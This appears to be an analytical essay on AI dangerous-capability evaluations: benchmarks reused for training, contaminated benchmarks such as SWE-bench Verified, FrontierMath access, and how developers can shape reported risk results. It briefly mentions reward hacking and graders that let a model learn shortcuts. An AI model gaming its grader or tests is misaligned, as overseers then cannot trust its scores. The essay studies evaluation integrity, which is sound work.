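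Evaluators don't always expect their tests to be used for training. The benchmark Terminal-Bench came out in May 2025, and its makers were "surprised" to see people use it for reinforcement learning and for generating fine-tuning examples (Harbor, *Motivation*). They responded by supporting both uses. In November, they announced a harder version of the benchmark together with Harbor, a software package for "evaluating and optimizing agents" (Terminal-Bench, 2025).

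A developer can also fine-tune a model on successful attempts alone. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, tried this with capture-the-flag puzzles, the type of task AISI used in its early cyber tests. They turned 658 public puzzles into a training environment and had two existing models attempt them. They kept at most two successful runs per puzzle, which left 486 transcripts covering 274 puzzles. Fine-tuning smaller models on these transcripts raised their scores by up to 9.9 percentage points on three public benchmarks, including Cybench, which developers have used to assess cyber risk.

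The researchers had removed the puzzles that overlapped with those benchmarks, so the gain didn't come from seeing the answers. A developer can evidently raise its score on a test by training on similar tasks, perhaps with only a few hundred examples. The effect on a leading model could be much smaller, since the best of the fine-tuned models solved only 31.9% of the benchmark tasks at the first attempt. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) also criticises the selection method, because finding the hidden text was the only check on a run before it became a training example. Nobody examined how the model had found it.

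### Why the same tasks suit both uses

A short derivation shows how closely a trainer's needs match an evaluator's. It is a mathematical argument under simplifying assumptions, not an experimental finding.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent. Call the grade *x*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average grade is *p*, so a success is 1 − *p* above the average and a failure is *p* below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

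*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3, this is 0.21. It measures the typical size of the training weights and is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

An evaluator wants to estimate the model's ability. The simplest statistical model for this is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives the model an ability θ and the task a difficulty *b*, and assumes that

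*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The derivative of the log probability of a result with respect to θ shows how strongly that result should change the estimate of θ. It equals *x* − *p*, where *x* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *p* is the probability of success. With *p* = 0.3, a success pushes the estimate up with a weight of 0.7 and a failure pushes it down with a weight of 0.3, the same weights as in the training example. Statisticians define the information in a result as the average square of this derivative, so the information is also *p*(1 − *p*).

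The last column of the table gives the approximate number of attempts an evaluator needs to estimate ability with a standard error of half a unit, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.65 in the odds of success.

| Success rate | *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that 10 attempts include both a success and a failure | Attempts the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | more than 99% | 16 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 97% | 19 |
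| 10% | 0.09 | 65% | 44 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 26% | 137 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10% | 404 |

Measuring a model's ability and training it both work best with tasks it completes about half the time. An evaluator who picks the most informative tasks for a particular model therefore unintentionally picks good training material for it.

The Rasch model assumes that a single ability explains all the results, that the evaluator knows how difficult each task is, and that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Simulated cyberattacks don't quite meet any of these assumptions. The derivation for training also assumes that the program only subtracts the average grade. GRPO, a common method of this type, originally also divided by the spread of the grades, which flattens the curve but leaves the peak at 50%. The variance also measures only how strong the training signal is, so if the grader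 accepts a shortcut, a strong signal can teach the model to take it.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, even though the formula rates that task as highly as one the model passes 30% of the time. This is probably because the model keeps improving during training, so it will soon find the harder task more useful and have nothing left to learn from the easier one.

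If a regulator only wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack at all, one genuine success is enough, so very hard tasks can be good evidence even while they are poor training material. The derivation doesn't cover this case.

Partial credit reduces this difference. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) argues that pass-or-fail scores are too coarse for agents that rarely finish a cyber challenge but often complete part of one. If the grader scores each stage, as in "The Last Ones", unfinished attempts can receive different grades. A trainer with a copy of the range and its grader could then reinforce the attempts that got further.

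### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as part of its work on dangerous capabilities. At the time, its Preparedness Framework included a risk category for model autonomy, and the ability to do software engineering without help was a key part of that category's Medium level. OpenAI used the benchmark as one of several tests for that level.

Each task comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code to fix it. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI had found that many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair or impossible, so scores understated what models could do, which is a dangerous error in a risk assessment. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, rejected 68.3% of them and published 500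 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, about twice its score on the original set.

Removing the bad tasks made the benchmark a better measure of both risk and progress in programming, a capability that AI companies sell. An impossible task has a success rate of zero, so it provides no useful signal for evaluation or training.

The industry adopted SWE-bench Verified for commercial purposes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as a standard metric in announcements of new models. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, though some of the rise probably came from better scaffolds. The format also spread to training. Barber and Denain's first example of a typical training environment is a software repository with a bug to fix and tests to pass, which they compare to SWE-bench Verified. One supplier told them that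 coding environments had since moved towards more realistic tasks, where the model also uses other tools a programmer would use.

By then progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 tasks made up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to pass by solving the problem as described, no model could score above 83.6% that way, and the best score was already within three points of that limit.

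Some models had solved tasks that should have been close to impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of some tasks or reproduce the original fixes, so they must have seen this material in training. This needn't have been deliberate, since the problems and solutions are public and developers train on public code. OpenAI, which had warned in 2024 that contamination was likely, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

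A test that OpenAI had prepared to track a risk became a target for the whole industry, and within 18 months it had lost most of its value as evidence. This doesn't show that the test caused models to improve at programming. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, and companies had strong reasons to train on programming whatever OpenAI's safety staff did.

### Anthropic's cyber training for defenders

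Anthropic has publicly described improving a capability that it also monitors as a danger. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), it explained that Claude's earlier cyber skills were by-products of general training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it assigned a small research team to improve the model at finding and repairing flaws in code and at testing simulated networks for weaknesses. It wanted defenders to benefit before attackers did, and it avoided work that clearly favours attack, such as writing malware. CyberScoop quotes the company's distinction between skills that help defenders and "dominantly offensive capabilities".

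To measure the improvement, Anthropic used public benchmarks, including Cybench, which it had tracked for more than a year. With 10 attempts per task, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the Cybench challenges, compared with 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. On CyberGym, which uses real open-source software, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced known flaws in 66.7% of programs when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports both benchmarks in its chapter on cyber capabilities, so readers learned about risk from the same tests that showed the research team how well its training was working.

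Anthropic valued outside benchmarks partly as a check that it was not "simply teaching to our own tests". Such a check gives a developer feedback on capabilities even if nobody trains on the benchmark. A team that has tried a new training method needs to know whether the skills it produced carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and can use an independent test to find out.

The figures don't show how much the dedicated work achieved, because Sonnet 4.5 was also a better model in general and Anthropic published no comparison with a version that lacked the cyber training. Defence and attack also overlap more than the plan suggests, since attackers need to find flaws too. Repairing flaws is much more specific to defence, and the results there were weaker. Claude judged 15% of the model's repairs to be equivalent to the human ones, but this probably understates how many were correct, since a different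 repair can also work.

Cybench is no longer much use for comparing the strongest models. According to the *Cybench* page of an independent index of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved every challenge in the 35-task version that Anthropic runs, so *p*(1 − *p*) is zero for both and their scores can't be used to tell which is stronger.

### Feedback that improves safeguards

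An evaluation can also lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards. This safety feedback is different from feedback that helps the developer make the model more capable. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the resulting change would raise the model's score when it is tested with safeguards off. Training the model to find software flaws would raise that score, while a better filter for dangerous requests would not.

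In 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High capability in that field. It treated the launch as High anyway, as a precaution, and this activated the corresponding safeguards. The assessment led to more protection without giving the model any new ability. OpenAI made this decision itself, but a finding from a government tester could prompt the same response.

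The two kinds of feedback often require different information. A company needs to know how close the model is to a threshold when deciding whether to activate safeguards, and it needs the prompts that got through a filter when closing a gap in it. Neither task requires a step-by-step account of where the model failed in a simulated attack.

Anthropic has used the results of its evaluations and investigations to get better at catching people who misuse Claude for cyberattacks. Examples of attacks can help a detector recognise them, but could also help train a model to carry them out. Whether these examples count as safety feedback depends on how the developer uses them, which outsiders usually can't see.

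### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, concerned a developer's privileged access to a test, although FrontierMath is not a dangerous-capability evaluation. The research organisation Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models (Fortune, 2025). On the same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, though earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

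In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to prevent leaks, while OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied in the same thread that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder. He added that there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

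Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms in more detail. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 launch, but even then it did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them. Epoch also admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work.

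Epoch was still finalising the holdout set when it published this statement, so it could not yet check the 25% score using problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test, The Decoder reported.

Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main benefit of having them. A company with its own copy of a test can run it as often as it likes during development, compare methods and keep whatever scores best, all without training on the problems. As one of them put it, "Evaluating many small models and checkpoints helps you get further faster." A company that has to send each finished model to Epoch gets only an occasional score.

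This argument is good in general, but it probably applied less to FrontierMath in 2024. A model that scores 2% solves about 6 of 300 problems, and chance would typically move that number by two or three. OpenAI could have learned very little by comparing small experimental models that all scored near zero. At o3's level, about 75 solved problems, chance moves the total by seven or eight, so a real improvement of 20 or 30 problems would be easy to distinguish from chance. OpenAI's access was therefore becoming much more useful for development at about the time the public learned of it.

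## Whether outside evaluations speed up AI development

OpenAI could use FrontierMath during development because it had its own copy of most of the problems. A broader complaint is that even evaluators who never hand over a task may help companies build stronger models sooner by finding out what AI models can and can't do, and so do capability work in the name of safety.

Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that he had met a widespread belief, mainly among people who worry about AI systems taking over, that measuring general abilities may be "actively counterproductive". He disagreed. Christiano had helped to launch ARC Evals, later METR, and wrote the post at the group's request.

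### How a test could help developers

Researchers tend to work towards what they can measure. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 AXRP podcast interview with METR's founder, host Daniel Filan said a benchmark can "put a field on a track". His example was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image-recognition programs. SWE-bench Verified later had much the same effect on AI programming.

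A developer may need only a description of an evaluation's tasks to train its models on similar ones. METR has published a description of each task in HCAST, a collection it uses to test models on software work. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company could generate similar tasks or buy them from a supplier, and that METR's measurements relied on only 14 tasks in the range of a few hours. Most of those were cyber puzzles or machine-learning engineering, which developers were training their models to do anyway.

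Published scores also reach investors and rival companies. A steep rise in scores may attract money, and a company that sees a competitor ahead has a reason to hurry. Christiano accepts that this happens. In his view, people who have underestimated AI may invest more once they learn from a test that they were wrong, and researchers who better understand a model's limits may come up with better ideas.

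The critics' remaining argument is that an evaluation does only harm, however small, if the officials and executives who see a worrying result do nothing. A score alone doesn't require anyone to act, so someone has to decide beforehand, through a law or a commitment, what it will lead to.

### What developers would have anyway

Outside evaluators may have been supplying tests that developers had neglected to build. Barnes told AXRP in 2024 that she had seen little evidence of very good benchmarks hidden inside the companies, and that building tests is tedious work that most researchers avoid. She was therefore not sure of the usual reply, which is that an outside test teaches developers little and the public a lot because developers already have larger test suites of their own.

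The reply looks stronger now that developers have started to buy training tasks in bulk. METR's original study used about 170 tasks. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, guessed that METR had spent between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars paying people to do the main set of tasks so that it could time them. Creating the tasks cost more. These costs are tiny beside what Anthropic reportedly considered spending on training environments, so a large developer could easily pay for a suite like METR's.

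Developers train heavily on automatically graded tasks, so models may do better on automatically graded tests than in real work. A main author of METR's study wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that to avoid this, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers' own, "which is hard". An evaluator who succeeded would have better evidence, but developers would very much like to train on its tasks.

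A second reply is that most evaluation sets are too small to train on. Most are too small to teach a model a broad skill from scratch, but Zhuo and colleagues' results with small models and cyber puzzles suggest that training on them could still raise a model's score.

Barnes also offered some evidence on elicitation techniques. Her team tested GPT-4 before its release and forecast how quickly the public would find ways to make the model do things the testers had thought it couldn't. The public found fewer than the team expected. GPT-4 kept improving, but mainly because OpenAI continued to train it. This suggests that the evaluators' prompting tricks would have helped OpenAI little, at least in 2023.

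The most important reply is that an accurate result can lead a company or government to hold a model back, and many safety policies depend on such results. Barnes said that she, Christiano and a colleague began thinking in late 2022 about what companies should commit to. This led to the idea of a policy specifying the results at which a developer would stop scaling up its models, and Anthropic was the first to publish one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on evaluations, argues that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" rely on accurate tests.

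Some findings have also led to action. OpenAI restricted Astra after tests that were largely its own, but the National Cyber Security Centre issued its warning after AISI's Zero Energy result. An outside result can evidently change what a public body does, although advice to network owners does not limit the company that built the model.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano wanted ARC Evals to share not just scores but also the tasks, descriptions of where models were strong or weak, and details of how the testers had built their agents, where these were hard to separate from the results. He guessed that a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent". His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

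He thought the benefit of evaluations was that they prevent the mistakes people make when they underestimate a model. A developer that doesn't know what its model can do will spend too little on preventing theft, or trust a precaution that the model can get around. He also thought that governments respond mainly to dangerous abilities they know about.

He gave several reasons for thinking that outside evaluations do little to speed up AI development. The people keenest to build AI quickly were already spending so much that further enthusiasm would bring diminishing returns. They also knew the models well from daily use, so published tests would mostly inform outsiders. And he thought recent progress had come from larger models and more efficient training, which hadn't required researchers to know in detail what models could do.

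He also argued that some of the lost time comes back. If companies invest earlier, they use up the easy improvements earlier, and later progress slows. Suppose that a finding speeds up progress by one day now and that *r* days come back later, each worth *v* present days for reducing risk. The net effect, in present days, is

*rv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5 for better AI agents. He thought a day of technical safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, so *v* = 2 and the two effects cancel. For policy work, he expected later days to be worth more than twice as much, which would make the trade a good one.

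The result depends heavily on *r*, for which Christiano would accept any value from 0 to 0.9. If *r* is 0.2, a later day has to be worth five present ones to break even. Christiano notes that *r* averages zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the future a day closer. Time is therefore recovered only in areas where companies have invested too little and will soon catch up. AI agents were such an area in 2023, but developers now spend heavily on them, so speeding them up today would probably give back less time.

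Other parts of the post are also out of date. Christiano thought that better agents might be good for safety because people would build them from steps humans could follow, and that agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking is now a main concern for people who build training tasks. Training on individual tasks has also made detailed knowledge of a model's failures more useful to developers than it was when most progress came from scaling. As he says, his case for sharing results doesn't depend on the claim about agents, but it does depend on the harm from acceleration being modest.

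Christiano's estimate of five or 10 to one also assumes that the public sees the information, because much of the benefit he describes comes from informing governments and other people outside the companies. If an evaluator sends a detailed report only to the developer, the developer can still take better precautions and improve the model, but nobody else learns anything. His estimate therefore doesn't justify that arrangement.

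### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at the centre of this dispute, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of mostly software and research tasks, having models attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people took.

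Forecasters have made the most use of METR's benchmark. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, called it "the best benchmark currently available", according to Witkin in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin thinks the benchmark's design doesn't justify its influence. METR's staff also warn that the date at which the AI Futures model predicts an automated programmer can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on one assumption about how the trend will bend, and that there is little data on that assumption.

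Safety researchers use the measure to judge how close AI is to speeding up AI research, the danger METR worries about most. Rein told AXRP that METR would be a lot more concerned at a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, because people might then delegate weeks of work to a model. He called this a heuristic and said "we don't really know".

The uses above affect what people expect from AI, and perhaps through that what they later decide. They are not decisions by an overseer, such as a regulator might make by delaying a release because the model had passed the 40-hour mark. When Barnes spoke to AXRP in 2024, METR had never been part of an official programme with power over a model's release.

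It would be hard to base such a decision on the number itself. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers 14 months of progress. METR later gave three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol.

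The horizon also varies with the kind of work. For tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Some jobs are worth giving to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon gives little information about whether it will. METR's author considers the long-run trend much more reliable than any single model's figure, because even large errors hardly change the slope when the tasks range from seconds to hours.

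The trend provides a rough check on whether publishing the graph sped up AI development. Rein said that METR first drew the graph around December 2024, using that year's models, and found a doubling time of four months. The study METR published in March 2025 used a longer series and found a doubling time of about seven months. The four-month rate has since been the better predictor, so the pace of progress after publication looks much the same as it was just before.

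This rules out very little. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the study, doubling every 3.5 months. METR's error bars for a single model have usually been a factor of two in each direction. If the true growth was between threefold and twelvefold, the doubling time was between 5.7 and 2.5 months.

If the graph had shortened the doubling time from 4 months to 3.8, companies would have made nine months' progress about two weeks sooner, and the horizon after nine months would have been only 9% higher. METR's data could not show a difference that small. They also can't show whether progress would have slowed without the graph.

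### What rivals do when they can see each other

A published result may change how carefully companies work as well as how fast. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied this with a mathematical model of two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Shevlane and colleagues cited the work when they warned about the effect of test results on competitors. The model makes these assumptions:

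- Each racer starts with a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and can't change it.
- Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a racer down, so its performance is *x* − *s*.
- Better performance makes winning more likely. If one racer's performance is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−*md*). The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race: at 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and at very high values the slightest lead wins.
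- The winner uses the technology. With probability *s* it works safely, and otherwise there is a disaster that hurts both racers equally.
- A racer values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η measures how much it minds losing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared what happens when two racers know neither's capability, only their own, or both. When both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them. A racer far ahead can be safe without losing its lead, and one far behind gains little by taking risks. But if the racers discover that they are close, both cut back on safety to get ahead.

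There is no general formula for the public case, but it is easy to work out for two racers who know that they are exactly equal. Each has an even chance of winning. If one of them reduces *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises at a rate of *m*/4, and winning safely is worth η more to it than a safe win by its rival. With both racers at safety level *s*, the gain is therefore *m*η*s*/4 per unit of safety given up. The cost is 1/2, because half the time the racer wins and then faces the extra risk of disaster itself. The two balance when

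*s* = 2 / (*m*η),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table uses η = 0.9, the value in the paper's main comparison.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Chance of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 12 | 77% | 81% |

Risk is highest when developers know they are equally matched, so the average risk across all possible gaps between them is lower. In the extreme case where the slightest lead wins, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.09 accepts a 90% chance of disaster, while one ahead by 0.9 accepts none.

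Averaging over all gaps, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in less decisive races and more dangerous in very decisive ones. With η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch comes at *m* = 6. At very low values of *m*, no racer finds cutting corners worthwhile, so the race is safe whatever the racers know.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force believed it. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik was a real public demonstration by a close rival, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite project that he had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples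 to show how the model works, so the examples don't test it.

For AI companies, the model suggests that publishing results helps if the leader is well ahead or if luck still matters a lot, and does harm if the companies are level and expect a small lead to decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and when racers are confident that progress will be fast. By making rapid progress look predictable, METR's graph might therefore persuade companies, whatever their positions in the race, that extra effort will reliably produce results.

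Companies already learn a good deal about their rivals by using their products. They therefore learn only a little more from a test of a released model, but could learn much more from a result for an unreleased one.

The model leaves out two important possibilities. Capability is fixed, so publishing a result can't attract money or speed up research, which is what the critics fear most. The racers also know exactly how much risk they are taking, which is why, in the model, racers who don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as those who do. A real developer may not know that its AI model can help with a cyberattack until somebody tests it, and not knowing about that danger doesn't make the developer more careful.

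Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's choices matter too, each racer benefits less from its own caution, and the overall risk rises. That version is closer to AI, where several companies release powerful models. In a forum summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to rely too much on any single model, including theirs.

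### What the balance depends on

An outside evaluation does more good than harm if

*q* × *L* > *t* × *c*.

Here *q* is the chance that the result corrects an overseer's wrong decision, *L* is the harm the correction prevents, *t* is the number of days by which the evaluation brings forward more powerful AI, and *c* is the harm from each of those days.

Only time the developer would not have saved anyway counts towards *t*. Suppose an outside tester reports a weakness that the company's own staff would have found three weeks later. The company gains at most three weeks, and gains nothing if it was waiting for more computing power during that time. The same applies to *q*, because a result that confirms a decision an overseer had already made prevents no harm, however alarming the result is.

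Some related quantities have been easier to measure. METR has estimated how fast horizons grow, and Zhuo and colleagues have estimated how much a few hundred transcripts can raise a small model's score. Neither estimate gives a value for *t*. Christiano's numbers cover more of the trade-off, but he offered them as guesses.

Asking developers how much time an outside test saved them would probably not settle whether outside evaluations speed up AI development. METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked with and without AI tools. Rein said that AI had slowed them down by about 20% on average, and that they had badly misjudged its effect on their speed. Staff at an AI company may be no better at judging how much an evaluator's report helped.

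An evaluator and a developer could run an experiment instead. The evaluator would divide its tasks into families, such as different kinds of network attack, and choose half of the families at random. The developer would receive full transcripts for those families and only an overall score for the rest. The evaluator would then test the developer's next model on new tasks from every family and compare the improvement in the two halves.

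Such a study would need to be large. Suppose improvement varies between families with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 20 families in each half, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/20), or 4.7 points, and the study would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were 13 points or more. With 100 families in each half, it could detect an effect of about 6 points. Skills learned from one family would help with others, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Researchers would still have to convert a gain in points into days, using the rate at which models normally improve.

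Weighing any speed-up against the benefits of outside evaluations also requires evidence on whether the results improve decisions. Before an evaluator reports a result, officials or company executives could write down what they intend to do and which finding would change their minds. Comparing this record with what they then do would show how often results change decisions. Finding out whether the new decisions were better would take longer, and if a model was held back, nobody would see the harm it might have done.

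## How results can be shaped before they are disclosed

A worrying result can change an official's mind only if the official learns of it, and the developer usually sees it first. Between the first test run and the published report, the developer's staff decide what to test, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and what to publish. Each decision can change how dangerous the model appears in the report, and most involve no false statement.

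| Choice | Makes the model look less dangerous | Makes it look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An early version, or one with safeguards on | The strongest version, with safeguards off |
| Elicitation | Plain prompts, few tools, a small token budget | Good tools, fine-tuning for the task, a large budget |
| Runs | One attempt per task, or the lowest score of several runs | Many attempts per task, with any success counting as a pass |
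| Scoring | Credit only for finishing the whole task | Credit for each stage |
| Threshold | A high one, or one reworded after the score is in | A low one |
| Timing | Testing before the model has finished improving | Testing the final version |
| Omissions | Leaving out the tests on which the model did best | Leaving out the tests it failed |

Several of these choices also reflect real difficulties in measurement. They become ways to shape a result when the person making them has seen, or can guess, how each option would affect it.

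Some developers report results only for models with safeguards on, which McCaslin and colleagues list among the faults of current reporting. These results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards after release. The choice of threshold also affects what is disclosed, because it determines whether the company can describe a score as "below the threshold", though it doesn't change the score itself.

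If a developer publishes its report on launch day, outsiders can't use it to object before the launch. The choice to leave a test out of the report is the hardest to check, because readers don't know to ask about it. When a report does mention a test, they can at least ask how many attempts the model had.

### Why a developer may want two figures

Much of the skill customers pay for is also needed to carry out a cyberattack. A developer may therefore want to show regulators a low score and customers a high one for the same model.

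A developer can put a low score in its risk report and a high one in its launch announcement without lying. For the risk report, its staff can give the model a basic scaffold and one attempt per task. For the announcement, they can use their best scaffold and count the best of several attempts. The gap between the two scores can be large. For example, allowing several attempts raised Google DeepMind's AI research score almost fivefold. An outsider with both documents can check whether the model had the same scaffold and number of attempts in each.

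The incentive can also favour a high figure. A company that sells security tools may be happy to tell customers that its model finds flaws nobody else can.

Results can also be biased downwards without anyone intending it. A team that gets an alarming score will probably look for a bug in the test before telling the chief executive, but it has less reason to look when the score is reassuring. If staff investigate only the alarming scores, they fix the bugs that made the model look too dangerous and leave the ones that made it look too safe.

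### What one clearance is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is over a dangerous-capability threshold. The developer has a test that wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time and rightly clears a safe one 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 are dangerous, and the test clears 30 of them. The other 700 are safe, and the test clears 630. So 30 of the 660 cleared models are dangerous, and one clearance lowers the regulator's estimate from 30% to about 4.5%.

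Now suppose the developer ran three independent tests of this quality and reported only the most favourable. A dangerous model fails to get any clearance with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so 27% of dangerous models get at least one. Almost every safe model does. The regulator receives the same report as before, but the chance that the model is dangerous has fallen only to about 10%. For *n* tests, the chance is

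0.3(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / [0.3(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.7(1 − 0.1ⁿ)].

| Tests run, best one reported | Dangerous models that get a clearance | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 22% |
| 30 | 96% | 29% |

After 30 tests, the clearance has told the regulator almost nothing.

The unreported results could have greatly raised or lowered the estimated chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer ran three tests and the two it didn't report found the model dangerous, the chance given all three results is 79%. If all three cleared the model, the chance is below 0.1%. An honest developer with three clearances is therefore also worse off when outsiders can't tell how many tests it ran, because they have to allow for unreported failures.

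The calculation assumes the tests make their mistakes independently. Real tests of one model often share a scaffold, a checkpoint and a team, so they tend to go wrong together. If they always did, three tests would provide no more evidence than one, and the reported clearance would still bring the chance down to 4.5%. Selection is most misleading when the developer can choose among tests that differ a lot.

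### When silence counts as bad news

A regulator might try to solve this problem by treating anything unreported as bad. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out when that succeeds. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a "persuasion game" in which a company seeking a sale or a favourable ruling chooses what to tell the buyer or regulator. The company may withhold information but can't misreport it.

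Suppose every model has a safety grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the developer knows the grade. If no developer published, a regulator would assume the average, which is 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 would then do better by publishing. The silent ones would now have grades of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish. That would leave grades of 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish too. Only developers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator could safely assume that silence means a 1, a process economists call unravelling.

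The argument holds only if disclosure places little burden on the developer and the regulator can tell that something is missing. In the 30% example, suppose everyone knows that the developer ran the test once and that it publishes only clearances. If it publishes nothing, the model must have failed the test, and the chance that it is dangerous rises to 79%. If there was only an even chance that the developer ran the test, silence raises the figure to just 43%. Many safe models would also have no published result because nobody tested them, so a developer can hide a bad result by publishing nothing.

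The regulator is worse off when the developer can keep testing. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a party that pays for each test, sees the result in private and decides whether to run another. The decision-maker can't tell how many tests were run, so the unravelling argument no longer holds. The party can still persuade the decision-maker if the tests are accurate enough and the decision-maker demands enough favourable results. A party with a bad case would have to pay for many tests to collect those results, and it gives up after several failures.

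The same approach helps in the 30% example. If the regulator requires three clearances, a dangerous model gets at least three in 10 hidden tests only 7% of the time. The chance that a model with three clearances is dangerous is then about 3%, even though the developer may have hidden seven failures.

In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, a party has to show more favourable results to persuade others if it has more to gain or if its tests are cheap. Both conditions can apply to AI developers, because a release can be worth billions of dollars and many automated tests cost little to repeat. In the model, a party that has too much at stake and can show only a limited number of results cannot persuade others at all.

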